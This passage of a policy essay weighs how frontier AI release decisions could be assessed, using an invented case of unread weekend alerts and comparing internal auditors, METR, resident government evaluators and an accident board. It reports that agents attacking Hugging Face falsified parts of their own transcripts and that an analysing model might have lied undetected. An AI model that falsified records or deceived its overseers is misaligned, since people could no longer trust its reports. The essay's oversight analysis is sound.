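| Decision | Whether to release the model in a week's time, and on what conditions |
| Technical | The model scored 49% (range 42% to 56%) against a threshold of 50%. We expect one successful attack a year if staff read every severe alert promptly, and about eight with present weekend cover. |
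| Safety team | Wants to treat the model as over the threshold |
| Product team | Wants to keep the date, and puts the cost of delay at $2 million a week |
| Board | Believes that the model passed clearly |
| Regulator | Wants a contact who can withdraw the model at any hour |
| Individuals | The engineer who read weekend alerts stopped in March. You told us that only a score over the threshold would make you postpone. |
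| Unknown | How many attackers will try, and how closely the practice tasks resemble real break-ins |
| Not consulted | Customers, rival developers, likely victims |
| Option A | Release as planned |
| Option B | Release on the planned date, with software that suspends suspicious accounts at weekends until the company has a weekend shift |
| Option C | Postpone for eight weeks while the company hires a weekend shift, at a cost of about $16 million |
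| Our view | Option B, with a named person on call who can withdraw the model |

Option B would also lock out about two innocent customers every weekend, since there are two alerts a weekend and nine out of ten severe alerts on weekdays turn out to be false. A permanent shift would be better. Covering 62 hours takes 1.55 full-time jobs, or two after allowing for holidays and illness. At $350,000 per job, that would cost about $700,000 a year.

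The chief executive could still sign the page without understanding it. To guard against this, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a personal understanding statement, in which they claim to understand enough to make the decision, record what they do not grasp, and explain whether that matters. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company has framed the decision that way. Decision-makers have to show that they can explain and reason about each of these, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise their view.

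In the invented case, an assessor could ask the chief executive to predict what would happen to a severe alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. If she had seen only the green box, she would get it wrong. The question takes a minute, much less time than the full statement would. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI catastrophe. They designed tests of understanding, but no decision-maker has yet taken them.

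### What the technical result alone would support

A company that applied its threshold literally would release the model unchanged, because both 46% and 49% are below 50%. A more careful company would treat a doubtful score as over the threshold, as OpenAI says it does. It would then check whether staff respond to alerts within an hour, find January's excellent results, and also release the model unchanged. The full assessment leads to a release on the same day, but with the weekend gap closed. On these figures, closing the gap prevents about seven successful attacks a year.

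Technical analysts could have found the gap without interviewing anyone. If they had sent five harmless test alerts at random hours, the chance that at least one would arrive when nobody was reading is

1 − (106/168)⁵ ≈ 90%.

Random test alerts would have been cheaper and more reliable than hoping for a candid answer. But the company had already tested its response times and saw no reason to do so again until the interviews, from which it also learned why the earlier test had become misleading. Once the company knows about this kind of fault, it should add random test alerts to its routine checks and stop relying on interviews to find it.

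### Who could do the assessment?

Readers can compare possible assessors by asking whether they would have found the unread alerts and whether anyone could have stopped them from reporting the problem. The cost figures in the table are rough estimates for the invented case.

| Assessor | Would they find the gap? | Who could keep it quiet? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Yes, if they can read the alert log | Executives, unless the auditors report to the board | About $40,000 for a full assessment |
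| Outside evaluators, by invitation | Only if the developer lets them examine safeguards | The developer | Staff time, secure access and computing |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Probably | The regulator | About $7 million a year for five developers |
| An accident-investigation board | Yes, but only after an attack | Nobody at the company | A year or more for a major case |

Internal auditors are the cheapest option and know the company best. Three auditors working for two weeks would cost about $40,000, at $350,000 a year each. They could read the log on any day without negotiating for access. But most of the developers that Stelling and colleagues rated did not include internal audit in their written frameworks, and outsiders would have to trust the auditors' results without checking them.

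Outside evaluators are more credible, but only within the limits the developer sets. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the clearest example. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behavior. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had used since May. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so under similar terms METR could not have investigated unread weekend alerts.

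METR's experience also shows why assessors need the right to ask for more evidence. OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the investigators searched for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set of nearly 1,200, which raised the coverage to more than 90%. During that last visit, the investigators learned that some agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of their own transcripts.

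The investigation was supposed to take two days but took six, over three visits. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back, but it could have refused. METR had offered to publish with the incomplete data and explain the data's limits, and OpenAI at first accepted because collecting the rest would take longer.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. An evaluator's concern about future access can also influence a report without any censorship by the company. METR says it worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some choices in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

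A developer's say over an outside report can vary. For a May 2026 report on four developers, METR let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control. In August, OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response.

Outside evaluators can depend on a developer's technology as well as its permission. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

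### Government evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They asked for mandatory independent audits. METR's terms support their argument, since METR had no right to examine OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI's agreement.

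Some members of Congress want to go further and place evaluators inside the companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls for "truly independent monitors" to evaluate and report risks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release.

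The proposed SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the office of Representative Sara Jacobs quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, who wants "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work.

A resident evaluator would have a good chance of finding the weekend gap, because they might have been in the building in March when the engineer changed jobs. Over a year, they would learn whom people call, which may differ from the organization chart that a six-day visitor sees. The risk is that resident evaluators come to see things as their hosts do. To prevent this, the NRC, which has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants for decades, limits how long each one stays at the same plant. But each new inspector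 then has to learn the plant from scratch.

Funding would be a minor obstacle. Employing 20 evaluators, four at each of five developers, would cost $7 million a year at $350,000 per evaluator. Recruiting them would be harder, because anyone qualified could earn far more from the developers.

The evaluators' powers matter more than which institution they belong to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal under which a government center would have to test each model before release but could not block the release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the center's staffing. The institute also points out that with only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

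Anthropic prefers private assessors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft in which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would prevent the most blatant bribery. But if developers could choose their evaluators, an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Having the regulator assign evaluators and collect the fees would remove most of that incentive but would slow the process.

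Under the same draft, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours to report it after finishing their assessment. The agents' whole attack on Hugging Face took about that long, so a resident evaluator should be able to call the regulator immediately.

### An accident-investigation board

Unlike METR, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents, sets the scope of its own investigations and can compel people to hand over documents and testify. It is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the company. It can recommend changes but not order them. The law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of civil lawsuits over damages, which makes it somewhat easier for witnesses to be frank.

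One commenter on METR's report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral investigator to have "NTSB-level access". A board like the NTSB would have been well suited to answering the open questions about July, such as who approved the restart of the tests. It might also have examined the regulators' role.

A board of this kind is poorly suited to the invented release because it would begin investigating only after the first successful weekend attack. Major NTSB investigations commonly take a year or more, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. But the board's findings about how companies staff their alert systems would be useful to every other developer. The board would be more useful if it also investigated near misses, such as June's alert at OpenAI, though someone would first have to require companies to report them.

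For an ordinary release, the best choice seems to be internal auditors who report to the board of directors, along with a resident evaluator who can read their work and question the same staff. Outside evaluators are better suited to difficult technical tests, and an accident board to serious incidents. Combining them costs more than using any one alone, but each could catch mistakes the others miss.

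### Short release cycles

A developer that releases a model every six or seven weeks could reasonably object to a full assessment each time, since one took two weeks in the invented case. Most of what the assessors learn about the organization stays true from one release to the next, so they can instead do two full assessments a year and update them before each release. With eight releases a year, two full assessments at six person-weeks each and eight updates at one person-week each would take 20 person-weeks and cost about $135,000. Eight full assessments would take 48 person-weeks and cost about $325,000.

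A standing assessment goes out of date. One finished in January would have recorded excellent weekend cover. The company therefore needs a rule that it will reopen the assessment after certain events, such as a change in who handles alerts or the departure of anyone the assessors named.

Legislators face the same problem. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* describes a House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would require licensed independent organizations to audit large developers twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the draft's sponsors later introduced its audit provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The developer in the example would release about four models between audits. Twice-yearly audits would suit the parts of an organization that change slowly, but they would not replace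 a check before each release.

The White House has set a shorter timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired in a rush may know little about the company, but can at least start learning before the next release.

### Trade secrets

Developers have real secrets, including how they train their models, and OpenAI removed details of this kind from METR's report. But much organizational evidence, such as the fact that the chief executive saw a green box, has no commercial value to a competitor.

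Publishing some findings could also invite attacks. If the assessors find that nobody reads alerts at weekends, for example, they should tell the company and the regulator at once and publish only after the company has closed the gap. The public would have to wait, and the company could use the delay to avoid publication altogether. Setting a publication date in advance would help.

METR's redaction statement is a good model for the published version. On the first page, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Adding such a statement takes almost no effort. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important, but that is easier than trusting the company's.

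### Rehearsed answers

Company lawyers will prepare employees for interviews, especially now that California is suing OpenAI. A well-prepared manager can easily say that the company takes every alert seriously, but it is much harder to produce a record of a response that never happened. That is why the most productive request in the invented case was to see the last severe alert from a Sunday. Random test alerts work for the same reason, although some people lose a night's sleep and the company has to keep the timing secret from the staff who will receive them.

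Assessors can also promise junior employees confidentiality. Employees then answer more frankly, but anyone they criticize may be unable to reply properly. A reasonable compromise is to use a confidential statement only as a lead to records or to witnesses who will speak openly, as the assessors did with the story about the product manager. Assessors who do this will sometimes drop a true accusation because they can't confirm it.

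Employees also need protection if they contradict the official account. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the Great American AI Act would extend leading state protections against retaliation nationwide. Protection should explicitly cover what an employee tells an assessor, even if it turns out to be wrong.

### Assessments that become a formality

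Barrett and colleagues warn that safety documents may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and can have AI write the documents. Organizational assessments are especially easy to fake, because an AI model could write a convincing account of four departments' views in a minute without anyone consulting the departments.

A company can make this harder by requiring assessors to keep their interview notes and include predictions that someone can check later. In the invented case, they might predict that staff will open every severe alert within an hour during the first month. Checking this against the log would take an afternoon. If the prediction is wrong, the company learns something about both its alert system and its assessors.

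The company should also count how often an assessment changes a decision. If serious assessments led to a change in one release out of five, the chance of ten releases in a row without any change would be only about 11% (0.8¹⁰), so such a run would be fair reason to suspect that people were just filling in the form. But counting changes would tempt assessors to insist on trivial ones, so someone else, perhaps a director, should decide which changes were worth making.
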